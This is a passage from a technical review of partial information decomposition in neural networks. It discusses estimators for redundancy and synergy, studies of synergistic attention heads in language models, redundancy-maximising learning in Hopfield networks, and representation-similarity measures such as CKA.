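For the two four-level neurons, this reduces the spurious joint information from 0.097 to about 0.032 bits, slightly less than the 0.039 bits the neurons appear to have separately. The excess synergy therefore disappears. The method works best when the neurons are only weakly correlated within each class, which may not be true of neurons that duplicate each other.

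Artificial networks are easier to sample than brains because we can run them on as many inputs as we like. With a million labelled pictures, the sampling bias for two four-level neurons is only 0.0001 bits. The bias is therefore manageable for pairs of neurons with few levels, but not for whole layers, where the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Exact answers for small discrete systems

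Even when the probabilities are known exactly, BROJA requires a search over all joint distributions that preserve both source–target marginals. For discrete variables this is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Standard software solves it to high precision when the variables have few values. *MaxEnt3D_Pid* (2019) extends the approach to a related decomposition with three sources.

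The size of the table limits the method. Two four-level neurons and ten classes need 4 × 4 × 10 = 160 probabilities. If each source is a group of five such neurons, the table has about 10 million. Halder and colleagues therefore convert their language-model embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, into discrete categories before calculating BROJA. Merging a source's values can lower its BROJA redundancy with the other source but cannot raise it, so the categories can hide shared information. A small sample can also make information appear shared when it isn't.

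### Gaussian formulas

If the variables are Gaussian, their covariances determine the decomposition, and the number of unknowns grows only with the square of the number of neurons. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, computed BROJA for Gaussian variables by gradient descent. They tested the method on a two-dimensional system with a known answer, then repeatedly doubled the system by joining independent copies of it. Each atom should double as well, and it did so with small errors up to 128 dimensions. Their search considered only Gaussian joint distributions, but Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, proved that no other kind of distribution can give a lower minimum.

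No search is necessary any more. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, found an exact formula. It compares how much uncertainty about the target remains after reading each source. We can always choose directions for the target in which these uncertainties separate. Let λi be the variance that remains in direction i after reading X2, divided by the variance that remains after reading X1. Then

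U1 = ½ Σ max(0, log₂ λi)

U2 = ½ Σ max(0, −log₂ λi)

For example, suppose the target is two independent numbers, each with variance 1. X1 reduces the variances to 1/4 and 1/2, while X2 reduces them to 1/2 and 1/4. Each source has 1.5 bits of information about the target. The ratios of the remaining variances are 2 and 1/2, so each source has 0.5 bits of unique information, and the redundancy is 1 bit. Minimum mutual information would count all 1.5 bits as redundant.

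The formula's results agree with those of the earlier search methods to within a billionth of a bit, and it is up to a thousand times faster in tests with a 1,000-dimensional target. Sheelo and colleagues used it to analyse brain scans in 14.5 minutes. They estimate that the fastest earlier method would have taken 21 days.

Even with faster calculation, the formula requires more samples than the combined dimensions of the target and the larger source. Two layers of 1,000 neurons and a 1,000-dimensional target therefore need over 2,000 samples. Estimates can remain heavily biased well above this minimum. If the target and both sources are independent ten-dimensional Gaussian variables, the true information is zero, but with 100 samples the estimate is about 0.8 bits for each source and about 1.7 bits for the two together.

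Venkatesh and colleagues corrected the non-synergistic part of the information by the same percentage as the total. This worked in their simulations, but they had no proof that it would work elsewhere. Lorenz and colleagues developed corrections based on resampling the data, and the new formula makes these corrections practical for large systems.

In *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) give formulas for total synergy and each source's unique information when there are more than two sources. The formulas take less than a second to compute with 300 sources. In a test with five sources and 1,000 samples, the average estimates were within 0.003 nats of the true values. But the formulas rest on their earlier definition, which assigns unique information to two identical noisy sources. They also deliberately leave redundancy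 undefined for three or more sources, so the formulas are of little use for finding what many neurons share.

A bigger concern is that activations may not be close enough to Gaussian. In XOR, the two inputs and the output have no pairwise correlations, so a Gaussian formula gives zero information even though there is 1 bit of synergy. For simulated spike counts, Venkatesh and colleagues found that Gaussian estimates were close to the true BROJA values. However, Lorenz and colleagues warn that when the target is one of a few stimuli, the Gaussian method can report redundancy or synergy that clearly isn't there. Class labels are also discrete, so they may cause the same problem.

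### Neural networks that search for the minimum

Another approach uses a neural network to carry out BROJA's original search. The BATCH estimator, which Paul Pu Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, processes samples in small batches. For each class, the network assigns a weight to every pairing of an X1 value with an X2 value in the batch. Sinkhorn normalisation then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of this table until it preserves the joint distribution of each source with the target. Training adjusts the network to minimise the information that the two sources jointly provide about the target under the resulting distribution. If training stops too early, the estimate of unique information is too high and the estimate of redundancy is too low.

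BATCH accepts continuous, high-dimensional sources but needs a target with a finite number of values. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied it to 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The sources were the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and the target was the model's own answer. To get the model's answer from one source alone, they replaced the other with random noise of a similar scale. They trained the estimator on 1,500 to 3,246 questions per dataset and tested it on 500 to 1,083. The results therefore depend on how noise affects the model's answers as well as on the quality of the estimator, and there are no true values to compare them with.

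### Making the data Gaussian

Zhao and colleagues try to extend the Gaussian method to other data with normalising flows, which are neural networks that compute invertible functions. One flow transforms X1, another X2 and a third Y. Invertible transformations of individual variables don't change any of the BROJA atoms, so if the flows make both source–target pairs Gaussian, we can use the Gaussian method on the transformed data. Redundancy and unique information depend only on those pairs. Synergy also depends on the total information from both sources, and the flows aren't trained to make all three variables jointly Gaussian.

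The table gives some of their results on artificial data. The first system comes from distorting Gaussian variables. It has sources of 100 and 60 dimensions and a two-dimensional target. The other two systems have discrete labels.

| System | Method | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted Gaussian | True value | 5.71 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.57 |
| | Gaussian method without flows | 1.48 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.13 |
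| | Flows | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Redundancy only | True value | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | BATCH | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| | Flows | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergy only | True value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| | BATCH | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| | Flows | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

On the distorted data, the plain Gaussian method assigns the unique information to the wrong source. The flows identify the right source but miss about a quarter of the redundancy and more than half of the synergy. The test also favours the flows, because undoing the distortion is guaranteed to produce Gaussian variables, which is not true of real activations. In the synergy-only system, both methods find some redundancy where there is none and miss much of the synergy.

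The flow method's results on real datasets are harder to believe. Two of the datasets, UR-FUNNY and MUStARD, have yes-or-no labels for humour and sarcasm, so the sources together can provide at most 1 bit of information about the label. Yet the four atoms add up to between 1.26 and 1.45 for UR-FUNNY, and to as much as 1.88 for one pair of sources in MUStARD. The proof that flows preserve information assumes continuous variables, but these labels are discrete.

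Zhao and colleagues treat the higher totals as evidence for the method, because models reach over 75% accuracy on many of these datasets while BATCH often finds a total below 0.5. But 75% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no label requires only 0.19 bits of information, so BATCH's lower totals are plausible.

### Shared exclusions with continuous activations

Shared exclusions needs no search, since it defines redundancy directly in terms of probabilities. For continuous sources, we can replace "X1 is x1 or X2 is x2" with "X1 is very close to x1 or X2 is very close to x2". If both sources are single numbers and we use the same small distance for both, the shared information becomes

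i(y; x1, x2) = log₂ { [p(x1|y) + p(x2|y)] / [p(x1) + p(x2)] }

where p now stands for a probability density. David Ehrlich and several colleagues published a nearest-neighbour estimator for the continuous measure in 2024. It looks for samples that are close to the original in either source, whereas an ordinary nearest-neighbour estimator requires them to be close in every variable. Lyu and colleagues note that this family of methods works for any number of sources.

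Unlike BROJA, the formula gives a redundancy that depends on the scale of the variables. If we double all of X1's values, its density halves and X1 gets less weight in both sums. This is a problem because in many neural networks, we can double a neuron's activation and halve the weights applied to it without affecting the output. The researcher therefore has to fix a common scale first, for instance by giving every neuron the same variance, and the result depends on that choice.

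### Too many neurons for the lattice

None of these estimators makes computing the full lattice practical for a layer. Riedl and Rosas describe several alternatives, including computing only a few chosen atoms, summarising the whole system in one number such as the O-information, and decomposing small subsets and combining the results.

Pairs are the easiest subsets to analyse, and a layer of 100 neurons has only 4,950 of them. However, analysing pairs misses information that requires three neurons, such as whether an odd number of three independent bits are 1. Analysing triples can detect it, but there are far more triples than pairs, and each needs more data. Ignoring larger groups can still make sense when samples are scarce. In simulations with five sources, *An Approximation Scheme for Multivariate Information based on Partial Information Decomposition* (2020) found that approximations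 built from smaller groups had less bias and were more stable.

Ehrlich and colleagues propose two other shortcuts for large layers. One is to draw random subsets of neurons, decompose each, and average the results, which describes a typical small group but may miss rare, important neurons. The other, which they call coarse-graining, is to treat groups of neurons as single sources. They use it to estimate representational complexity, the average number of neurons that an observer must read together to get a piece of information about the target. If the neurons are grouped in pairs, a piece that requires six neurons requires between three and six pairs. The true complexity is therefore between one and two times the value for pairs, provided no atom is negative.

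The choice of groups can completely change the measured redundancy. Suppose neurons A and A′ both detect dogs, while the XOR of B and C encodes whether the picture was taken indoors. The target consists of two facts, whether the picture shows a dog and whether it was taken indoors.

| Groups | Redundant | Unique (each group) | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A′, and B with C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
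| A with B, and A′ with C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both rows use BROJA on the same four neurons. The first grouping hides the duplication and the XOR inside the groups, while the second reveals both by separating the members of each pair. Attention heads and layers are natural groups because they are parts of the network's design, but an arbitrary division of a layer doesn't have that justification.

One can also reduce each source to a few dimensions. Venkatesh and colleagues kept only the first ten principal components of each brain region, the directions in which its activity varied most. In a vision model, such directions might reflect brightness and contrast, so discarding the rest could lose a small but reliable signal for dogs.

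### Counting only what a decoder can extract

All these difficulties come from trying to measure everything that an ideal observer could learn. Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a more modest quantity, usable information, which counts only what a decoder from some chosen family can extract. For a representation T and a label Y, it is

usable information = H(Y) − min over f of average[−log₂ f(Y|T)]

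where f(Y|T) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct label. To estimate it, we train a decoder and measure its average error on new examples. A common choice is a linear probe, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of activations.

With a linear decoder, the two inputs to XOR have no usable information about the output, although they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. The inputs to AND have the full 0.811 bits of usable information, because a weighted sum with the right threshold separates the two answers. If the next layer computes the XOR, usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. This violates the data processing inequality, but it means usable information can show that a layer has made the label easier to read, which mutual information can't do. A scrambled message also has no usable information if no decoder in the family can unscramble it.

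Information measured with a decoder is much easier to estimate. If the decoder is simple enough, real-valued activations need no bins or added noise. A decoder's expected error on new examples can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains given the activations, so poor training makes the estimate too low on average, whereas plug-in estimates are too high. However, the result depends on the decoder, and a very flexible decoder would need far more data to train.

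Kleinman and colleagues (2021) used the same idea to measure redundancy with the redundant information neural estimator (RINE). RINE trains one decoder on X1 and another on X2, and requires both to make the same prediction for every input. The redundancy is H(Y) minus the lowest average error the decoders can achieve under this constraint. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, applied RINE to a language model before and after training meant to make it forget certain texts. The sources were the final-layer activations of the two versions, and the target was whether a text was among those the model should have forgotten. The decoders were linear probes, so the method could handle activations of ordinary size.

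If two decoders must always agree, we can compute their prediction exactly from either source. With unlimited decoders, RINE therefore equals Griffith's common-function measure and has the same problem. Both are 0 for two neurons that each identify dogs correctly 90% of the time but make independent mistakes.

In practice, training penalises disagreement instead of forbidding it. With no penalty, the result is the average of the two sources' usable information, 0.531 bits for those two neurons. The result falls towards 0 as the penalty increases. The penalty's strength thus plays the same role as the tolerance in relaxed versions of the Gács–Körner common information.

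Goel and colleagues regard the estimate as conservative, so that a high value proves the model has kept some of the information. This is true only if the decoders agree. Suppose that half the texts are forgotten ones, the original model's activations identify them perfectly, and the new model's activations are unrelated to them. Without a penalty for disagreement, the formula would give 0.5 bits of redundancy when there is none. The remaining disagreement between the decoders is therefore as important to report as the redundancy.

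## What has been measured inside single networks

Researchers have decomposed the information inside networks that range from fewer than ten artificial neurons to language models with billions of parameters. The results seem to conflict. Redundancy grows during training in some networks, while in others unique information replaces it, and language models seem to have relatively little redundancy in their middle layers. Much of the conflict arises because studies measure the information neurons share about different targets, such as the correct label, the activity of the next layer, or the neurons' own activity a moment later. A few groups have also trained networks to maximise redundancy, which tests whether it can drive learning or only accompanies it.

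### Small networks during training

In an early study, *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) examined generative networks, which learn to produce data like their training examples. They tracked the information that groups of hidden neurons held about a target during training and found two phases. In a short first phase, the neurons learned redundant information about the target, and in the second they specialised, each learning unique information. Individual neurons in smaller networks also held more specific information about certain features of the input.

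The study compared neurons in pairs, which makes the second phase harder to interpret. A third neuron may also carry information that is unique to one neuron within a pair, so the layer could be less specialised than it appears from the pairs.

Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this problem by decomposing whole layers of five neurons, with each neuron as a source and the correct digit or object class as the target. They used shared exclusions as the measure and treated the training images as the whole population. Their summary was representational complexity, the average number of neurons that an observer must read together. They calculated it for some simple codes:

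| Code | Representational complexity |
|---|---|
| Four classes, with one neuron for each class | 1 |
| Four classes, numbered in binary, with two neurons for each digit | 1.21 |
| Sixteen classes, numbered in binary, with one neuron for each digit | 1.67 |
| Two classes, given by the XOR of two eight-level neurons | 1.89 |

In 20 networks that classified handwritten digits, complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. The last small layers of ten networks that classified photographs showed the same trend after an initial plateau, and ended close to the minimum of 1. Imitating the output format doesn't fully explain the fall, because when Ehrlich and colleagues made the digit networks answer in binary, a code with a complexity of 1.46, the hidden layers still ended below that value.

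So single neurons came to provide most of the information about the label. But a complexity near 1 doesn't show whether they provided the same information, because redundant and unique atoms both count as 1. Gutknecht and colleagues later measured a rise in average redundancy in a similar network, which suggests that the neurons did repeat some of it. Tax and colleagues found specialisation instead, but the networks had different tasks, and a layer of five neurons with eight levels each has ample capacity to repeat the 3.3 bits that identify a digit.

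The values also depend on the measure. Under shared exclusions, an XOR of two binary neurons has a complexity of about 1.42, compared with 1.89 for the eight-level version, although in both cases an observer needs both neurons to learn anything. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried an alternative measure by Reing and colleagues that uses only ordinary conditional entropies. It fell in the first part of training but showed no consistent order from layer to layer, so the evidence is stronger for a fall during training than for a fall through the layers.

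### Redundancy and resistance to damage

Redundant information can survive the loss of a neuron, so we might expect a network to become more redundant if it is at risk of damage during training.

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy in networks trained with different rates of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons. Some learned to output the XOR of two input bits, and others learned to copy the first bit and ignore the second. The sources were the neurons of one layer, mostly taken in pairs, and the target was the joint activity of the next layer. As the chance of switching off a neuron rose from 0 to 50%, redundancy in the hidden layers increased for both tasks.

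After training, neurons were permanently removed in order of their average synergy with the others in their layer. Removing the most synergistic neurons first reduced performance more than removing the least synergistic first, especially in the XOR networks. Dropout allowed the copying networks to lose over half their neurons before performance fell. It also made the XOR networks more tolerant of losing neurons with little synergy, but they remained sensitive to losing synergistic ones.

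Because Proca and colleagues changed the training conditions themselves, their experiments show that dropout increases both redundancy and robustness, though not that the redundancy accounts for all of the robustness. A weakness of the removal test is that ranking neurons by synergy may partly separate active neurons from idle ones. A neuron that always gives the same output has no synergy with any other neuron, and the network loses nothing when it is removed. Ranking neurons by their total information about the next layer would be a good comparison.

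Proca and colleagues also found that synergy increased as networks learned several tasks. In one set of tasks, an agent in a simulated 3D arena had to move forwards or backwards to reach a reward, and the types of barriers around it encoded the input bits. They suggest that a network can either reserve separate neurons for each task or reuse the same neurons and distinguish the tasks by the neurons' joint activity. Reusing neurons is more flexible but relies on synergy. Since the target was all of the next layer's activity, the measured synergy could also include information about activity that was irrelevant to the tasks.

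### Attention heads in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied the same distinction to much larger networks. They studied attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also studied DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The procedure has three steps:

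1. Each model writes 100-token responses to 60 prompts, which range from correcting a sentence to inventing a sport for Mars. At every token, the researchers record the length of each head's output vector, or of each expert's.
2. For every pair of heads, the two lengths at one token are the sources, and the two lengths at the next token are the joint target.
3. They average each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs and prompts, rank the heads on both, and subtract one rank from the other.

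Step 2 uses integrated information decomposition, which extends PID to systems that change over time. Ordinary PID classifies information by how the sources carry it. The extension also classifies it by how the two parts carry it at the next step, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of these. Persistent redundancy is information that each head carries on its own at both the current token and the next. Persistent synergy is information that only the two heads together carry at both tokens.

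In every model, the middle layers ranked highest for synergy relative to redundancy, and the early and late layers ranked lowest. The researchers call the middle layers a synergistic core. They then built two networks of the heads, one with connections weighted by synergy and the other by redundancy. The synergy network had short paths between most heads, and the redundancy network had more distinct clusters. Luppi and colleagues had earlier found a similar arrangement in human brain scans, with the most synergy in regions linked to complex thought.

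To check whether the architecture alone produces the pattern, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the analysis on saved versions of Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers published its weights at many stages of training. The earliest versions, whose weights were still nearly random, showed no synergistic core. The core appeared gradually as training continued, so the pattern is learned, at least in this model.

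The ranks only compare the heads of one model with one another. Some heads must rank as the most synergistic, even if every head has far more redundancy than synergy in bits. So the result shows that the balance is further towards synergy in the middle layers than elsewhere, not that synergy exceeds redundancy there.

### Does the measure find synergy between heads?

The choice of redundancy measure matters even more here than in an ordinary decomposition. The study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's I_min, but Riedl and Rosas describe the measure as minimum mutual information, and Rosas worked on both papers. Either measure treats the two halves of a two-bit copy as redundant, and two heads that don't interact can form such a copy.

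Take three imaginary pairs of heads, each of which has an output that is either long or short. In the first pair, both heads always match, and they keep the same length from one token to the next. In the second, the lengths are independent, and each head simply keeps its own. In the third, the individual lengths change at random, but whether the two lengths match stays the same. Only the third pair preserves something that an observer cannot see in either head alone. With minimum mutual information, the equations give:

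| Pair of heads | Total information about the next state | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching lengths | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent lengths | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lasting match or mismatch | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The measure assigns the independent pair twice as much synergy as the pair that really has some. Neither head in the independent pair predicts the other, so there is no persistent redundancy. But the measure wrongly assigns 1 bit of redundancy about the joint next state, and another bit when we swap the roles of present and future. For the totals to be correct, four other atoms must then be −1 bit each, and persistent synergy must be 2 bits. I_min gives the same values. BROJA, which assigns no redundancy to a two-bit copy, would give the independent pair no persistent synergy.

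A high rank could therefore mean that a head's output varies slowly and independently of the other heads. If so, the study may have found that middle-layer heads become active at different times, while early and late heads tend to rise and fall together. That would still be an interesting effect of training, but closer to specialisation than to synergy. Shared timing could also explain the clusters in the redundancy network, since heads that rise and fall together form groups. Brain regions could produce the same pattern for the same reason, so the resemblance to Luppi and colleagues' results may come partly from the shared method. Repeating the analysis with a measure that passes the two-bit copy test would help to test this explanation.

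Analyzing heads only in pairs misses information that requires three or more heads. Ehrlich and colleagues also point out that information two sources seem to provide only jointly may be available from a single source outside the pair. Information that appears synergistic between two heads could therefore be held by a third head alone.

Reducing each head's output to one number, its length, loses even more. The output is a long vector, and its direction carries much of the content that later layers use. If a head wrote one vector for "dog" and another of equal length for "cat", its recorded activation would be the same for both. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the length is a simplification. They also left out the multilayer perceptrons, the components between attention layers that hold a large share of a model's parameters and may store much of its factual knowledge.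 Because the target is the heads' own future activity, the study can't show whether the heads repeat any concepts, or which ones.

### Disabling and retraining the synergistic heads

Interventions provide the strongest evidence that the ranking captures something important. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled heads one after another and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered models' next-token predictions. They gave both models the same preceding text so that early differences couldn't accumulate. In all four models tested, disabling the most synergistic heads or experts first changed the predictions more than disabling them in random order.

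They also added noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a collection of competition math problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter of the heads, and least when it was in the redundant ones. They see this as a sign that redundancy makes the models more robust.

Redundancy doesn't quite explain the small effect, because it protects a network when one copy of some information is lost and another remains. Noise that damages the whole group of redundant heads may damage every copy at once, which should cause severe harm. The small effect suggests that these heads matter less for mathematics, or that their information is also available elsewhere. A better test would damage each head of a redundant pair separately, then both together. If the heads back each other up, the harm from damaging both should be much greater than the sum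 of the separate harms.

The heads' position in the network is another possible explanation. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model. Damage to the middle layers might be especially harmful for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

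Other researchers have found that removing some of a model's middle layers can have little effect on performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the tasks in those tests didn't require a model to combine much information. This is plausible, and one could check it by disabling the same heads on easy and difficult tasks.

The last experiment tested whether synergistic heads are also the best ones to train. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, updating only half its heads in each run. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, training the more synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the more redundant half (by about 5.0), with five runs per condition. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, there was no significant difference.

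They explain the contrast by saying that supervised fine-tuning tends to encourage memorisation, which could use any part of the network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. The experiment covers only one model and one subject, and it raises the same question about layers, because the more synergistic half would contain most of the middle-layer heads. The ranking is clearly useful for choosing which heads to train in this model, but it is still unclear whether it works because those heads are synergistic.

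### Training neurons to be redundant

All the networks described so far learned to perform a task, and researchers measured their redundancy afterwards. Makkeh and colleagues instead made redundancy the objective in their 2025 paper. Each neuron's two kinds of input are the sources, and its output is the target. The neuron changes its weights to increase a chosen combination of atoms, which are calculated with shared exclusions after the inputs are sorted into bins. It needs no error signal from the rest of the network.

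One network classified handwritten digits with ten neurons, one for each digit. One input to each neuron was the whole image. The other, given only during training, was a label indicating whether the image showed that neuron's digit. Training that mainly maximised the redundancy between the two inputs gave an accuracy of 89.7% on new images. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 91.9% and sets a limit for this design, because without the label each neuron performs the same calculation.

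Another of their experiments provides a rare check on the measure, because the correct answer was known. Eight neurons received images made of eight independent bars, and each was trained to maximise the information that it alone carried. Nearly all of them learned different bars. In the few cases where two neurons learned the same bar, their unique information was low and their redundancy was high, as expected.

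Training a neuron to encode only the information that the image and the label share doesn't discourage it from duplicating its neighbours. Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *What Should a Neuron Aim For?*, therefore gave each hidden neuron a third input, the activity of other neurons in its layer. The main objective was to maximise the atom for information that the image and the label both supply but the other neurons don't. With 100 hidden neurons, this objective alone gave 92.8% accuracy on handwritten digits. An automated search for how much weight the objective should give each of the 18 atoms and the remaining randomness raised accuracy to 94.9%, about the same as a network of that size trained by backpropagation, the standard method. With 2,000 neurons, accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation.

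The best objective for digits also gave a small reward for repeating relevant information that other neurons already had. For CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, the objective found by the search weighted repetition more heavily than differences between neurons. It reached 42.5% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for backpropagation. Some repetition between neurons seems to help, although the search shows only which objectives worked, not why.

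### Redundancy as a principle of memory

One result of this kind concerns Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory. Each neuron has the value +1 or −1, which it repeatedly updates to the sign of the weighted sum of all the other neurons' values. The network has stored a pattern if these updates leave the pattern unchanged. The network's capacity is the number of patterns it can store divided by the number of neurons. The classical training rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, gives a capacity of about 0.14, while the theoretical maximum is 2.

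Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, first measured redundancy in a classical Hopfield network of 500 neurons. The sources were a neuron's input from the rest of the network and its correct value in the stored pattern, and the target was its output. Redundancy was high while the number of patterns stayed within the network's capacity. Above capacity, redundancy fell, and information unique to the input from other neurons replaced it. The neurons still responded to one another, but no longer in a way that matched the patterns.

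They then trained networks of 100 neurons in which every neuron maximised this redundancy, measured with shared exclusions, and compared the result with other objectives:

| What each neuron maximises | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Classical rule, with no information objective | 0.14 |
| Redundancy between the network's input and the correct value | 1.59 |
| Mutual information between output and correct value | 1.62 |
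| Mutual information between output and both inputs together | 0.85 |
| Mutual information between output and the network's input | Stores no patterns |
| Redundancy minus synergy | Stores no patterns |
| Best weighted combination of atoms | 1.70 |

Training neurons to maximize redundancy raised the capacity more than tenfold, so in this setting redundancy can serve as a learning objective and is more than a symptom of successful learning. But maximizing ordinary mutual information with the correct value worked just as well and required no decomposition. Blümel and colleagues explain that below capacity almost all of this mutual information is redundant, so both objectives push the neuron in the same direction. They take this as support for redundancy as the underlying principle.

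Both objectives could equally be described as training the neuron to give the right answer. Blümel and colleagues prove that, for neurons with a sharp threshold, successful recall is equivalent to maximal redundancy between the network's input and the correct value. One of their two best combinations gave more weight to the unique information in the correct value than to redundancy. The decomposition does make a difference in one comparison, where redundancy by itself succeeded but redundancy minus synergy, which we can calculate without PID, failed completely.

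The capacity of 1.59 counts patterns that remain stable when the network starts in exactly the right state. A useful memory must also recover a pattern from a damaged version, and above about 0.8 patterns per neuron, none of the training methods in the comparison tolerated more than a tiny amount of damage. Capacity also depends on the details of training. Makkeh and colleagues had used nearly the same objective in a similar network and reached 0.35. Blümel and colleagues improved on this with a simpler rule for the neuron's output and a smoother way of sorting inputs into bins.

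The redundancy in these memories is between a neuron's input and a teaching signal, not between two neurons, so none of this shows that networks benefit from having many neurons that hold the same concept. The dropout experiments and the objectives that Schneider and colleagues discovered are more relevant to redundancy between neurons, and both suggest that a moderate amount is useful.

### Decomposing inputs and outputs

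Two studies from 2026 apply PID to large models without treating the models' internal parts as sources. These studies can show what a model's answer depends on, but not whether two components represent the same thing.

In the 26 vision-language models that Xiu and colleagues analysed, the image and the question had little redundant information about the model's answer on any of the four datasets. This is unsurprising, because redundancy can't exceed the information that the image alone gives about the answer. A picture of a street, for example, gives little information about the answer until we know whether the question is about the cars or the weather. The unique information from the image was small for the same reason.

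Synergy was more informative. Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate on two datasets, one of general visual questions and one that tests whether models report objects that aren't there. The rank correlations were about 0.75. These models also lost more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image, which suggests that the synergy estimates reflect real reliance on the image. The correlation with accuracy was weaker on a second test of false perceptions (0.36) and a set of medical questions (0.43). Information unique to the question mattered more on both.

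Xiu and colleagues also tracked how the answer develops inside the model. They applied the model's final output step to each intermediate layer and used the resulting provisional answer as the target. Synergy usually appeared in the middle to late layers and jumped at the last one. This is compatible with the synergistic core that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found in the middle layers, because a model can combine an image with a question in its last layer whether or not the heads there behave alike. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low during the training stage that only aligned images with text, and rose when the model began learning to follow instructions about images.

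Halder and colleagues applied the decomposition to the written reasoning of language models, comparing each step with all the earlier ones. A single piece of reasoning provides only one sample, so they used another language model to produce up to 50 versions of each problem with different numbers. They sorted the current step, the earlier steps and the answer into ten categories each, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, far too many to estimate reliably from about 50 samples.

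Their method identified repetitive steps more accurately than the simpler alternatives, but its accuracy was only 61.9%. They also report that responses with higher repetition scores tended to be longer, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.95 on a set of school mathematics problems. A response's score is the number of steps the method flags, so a longer response can score higher even if its steps are no more repetitive. The proportion of flagged steps would be a fairer measure.

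The scores may still have a practical use. Halder and colleagues fine-tuned a model on responses with low scores, and it gave shorter answers with little change in accuracy. But they chose between two responses to each problem, and the one with fewer flagged steps was probably often shorter, so choosing the shorter response might have worked just as well.

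## Information shared between different networks

Two networks trained separately have no neurons in common, but we can compare their activations on the same pictures. Good evidence that both have the concept of a dog, for example, would be a variable that we can compute from either network alone, with the two values matching on each picture, even unusual ones. Changing the variable inside each network should also change the networks' behavior in similar ways. Most published comparisons are weaker tests because they give a single score for the similarity of two whole representations, which doesn't tell us which concepts the networks share.

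### Centred kernel alignment

One popular score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. In its linear version, we calculate the covariance of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, and compare these with the covariances inside each network:

CKA = Σ (covariances between the networks)² / √[Σ (covariances within network 1)² × Σ (covariances within network 2)²]

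CKA is 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and a change of overall scale. It is 0 if no neuron in one network is correlated with any neuron in the other.

Suppose network 1 encodes brightness with a variance of 100 and, independently, whether the picture shows a dog with a variance of 1. Network 2 encodes only brightness, also with a variance of 100. The sum of squared covariances between the networks is 100² = 10,000, and the sums within networks 1 and 2 are 10,001 and 10,000. CKA is therefore 10,000/√(10,001 × 10,000), or about 0.99995, although network 2 has no information about whether the picture shows a dog.

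| Network 1 (variance) | Network 2 (variance) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness (100), dogs (1) | Brightness (100) | 0.99995 |
| Brightness (100), dogs (100) | Brightness (100) | 0.71 |
| Brightness (100), dogs (1) | Camera angle (100), dogs (1) | 0.0001 |

The second row differs from the first only in the scale of the dog variable, which doesn't affect its information. In the third row, the networks share only the dog variable, but CKA is almost 0. So neither a high nor a low CKA score shows whether two networks share a particular concept.

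### The platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the objects we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

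*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main evidence, an experiment by Huh and colleagues. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured what fraction the two models shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the trend was weak when similarity was measured with CKA.

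Neighbour agreement would do better than CKA on the first row of the table. If the dog variable is either +1 or −1 and brightness varies continuously, nearly all of a dog picture's neighbours in network 1 are dogs of similar brightness, while only about half of its neighbours in network 2 are dogs. With 1,024 pictures, the agreement would be about 0.5. It would be only slightly lower if network 2 also encoded whether the picture was taken indoors, so the score doesn't show which information differs between the networks.

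### Larger models and larger collections

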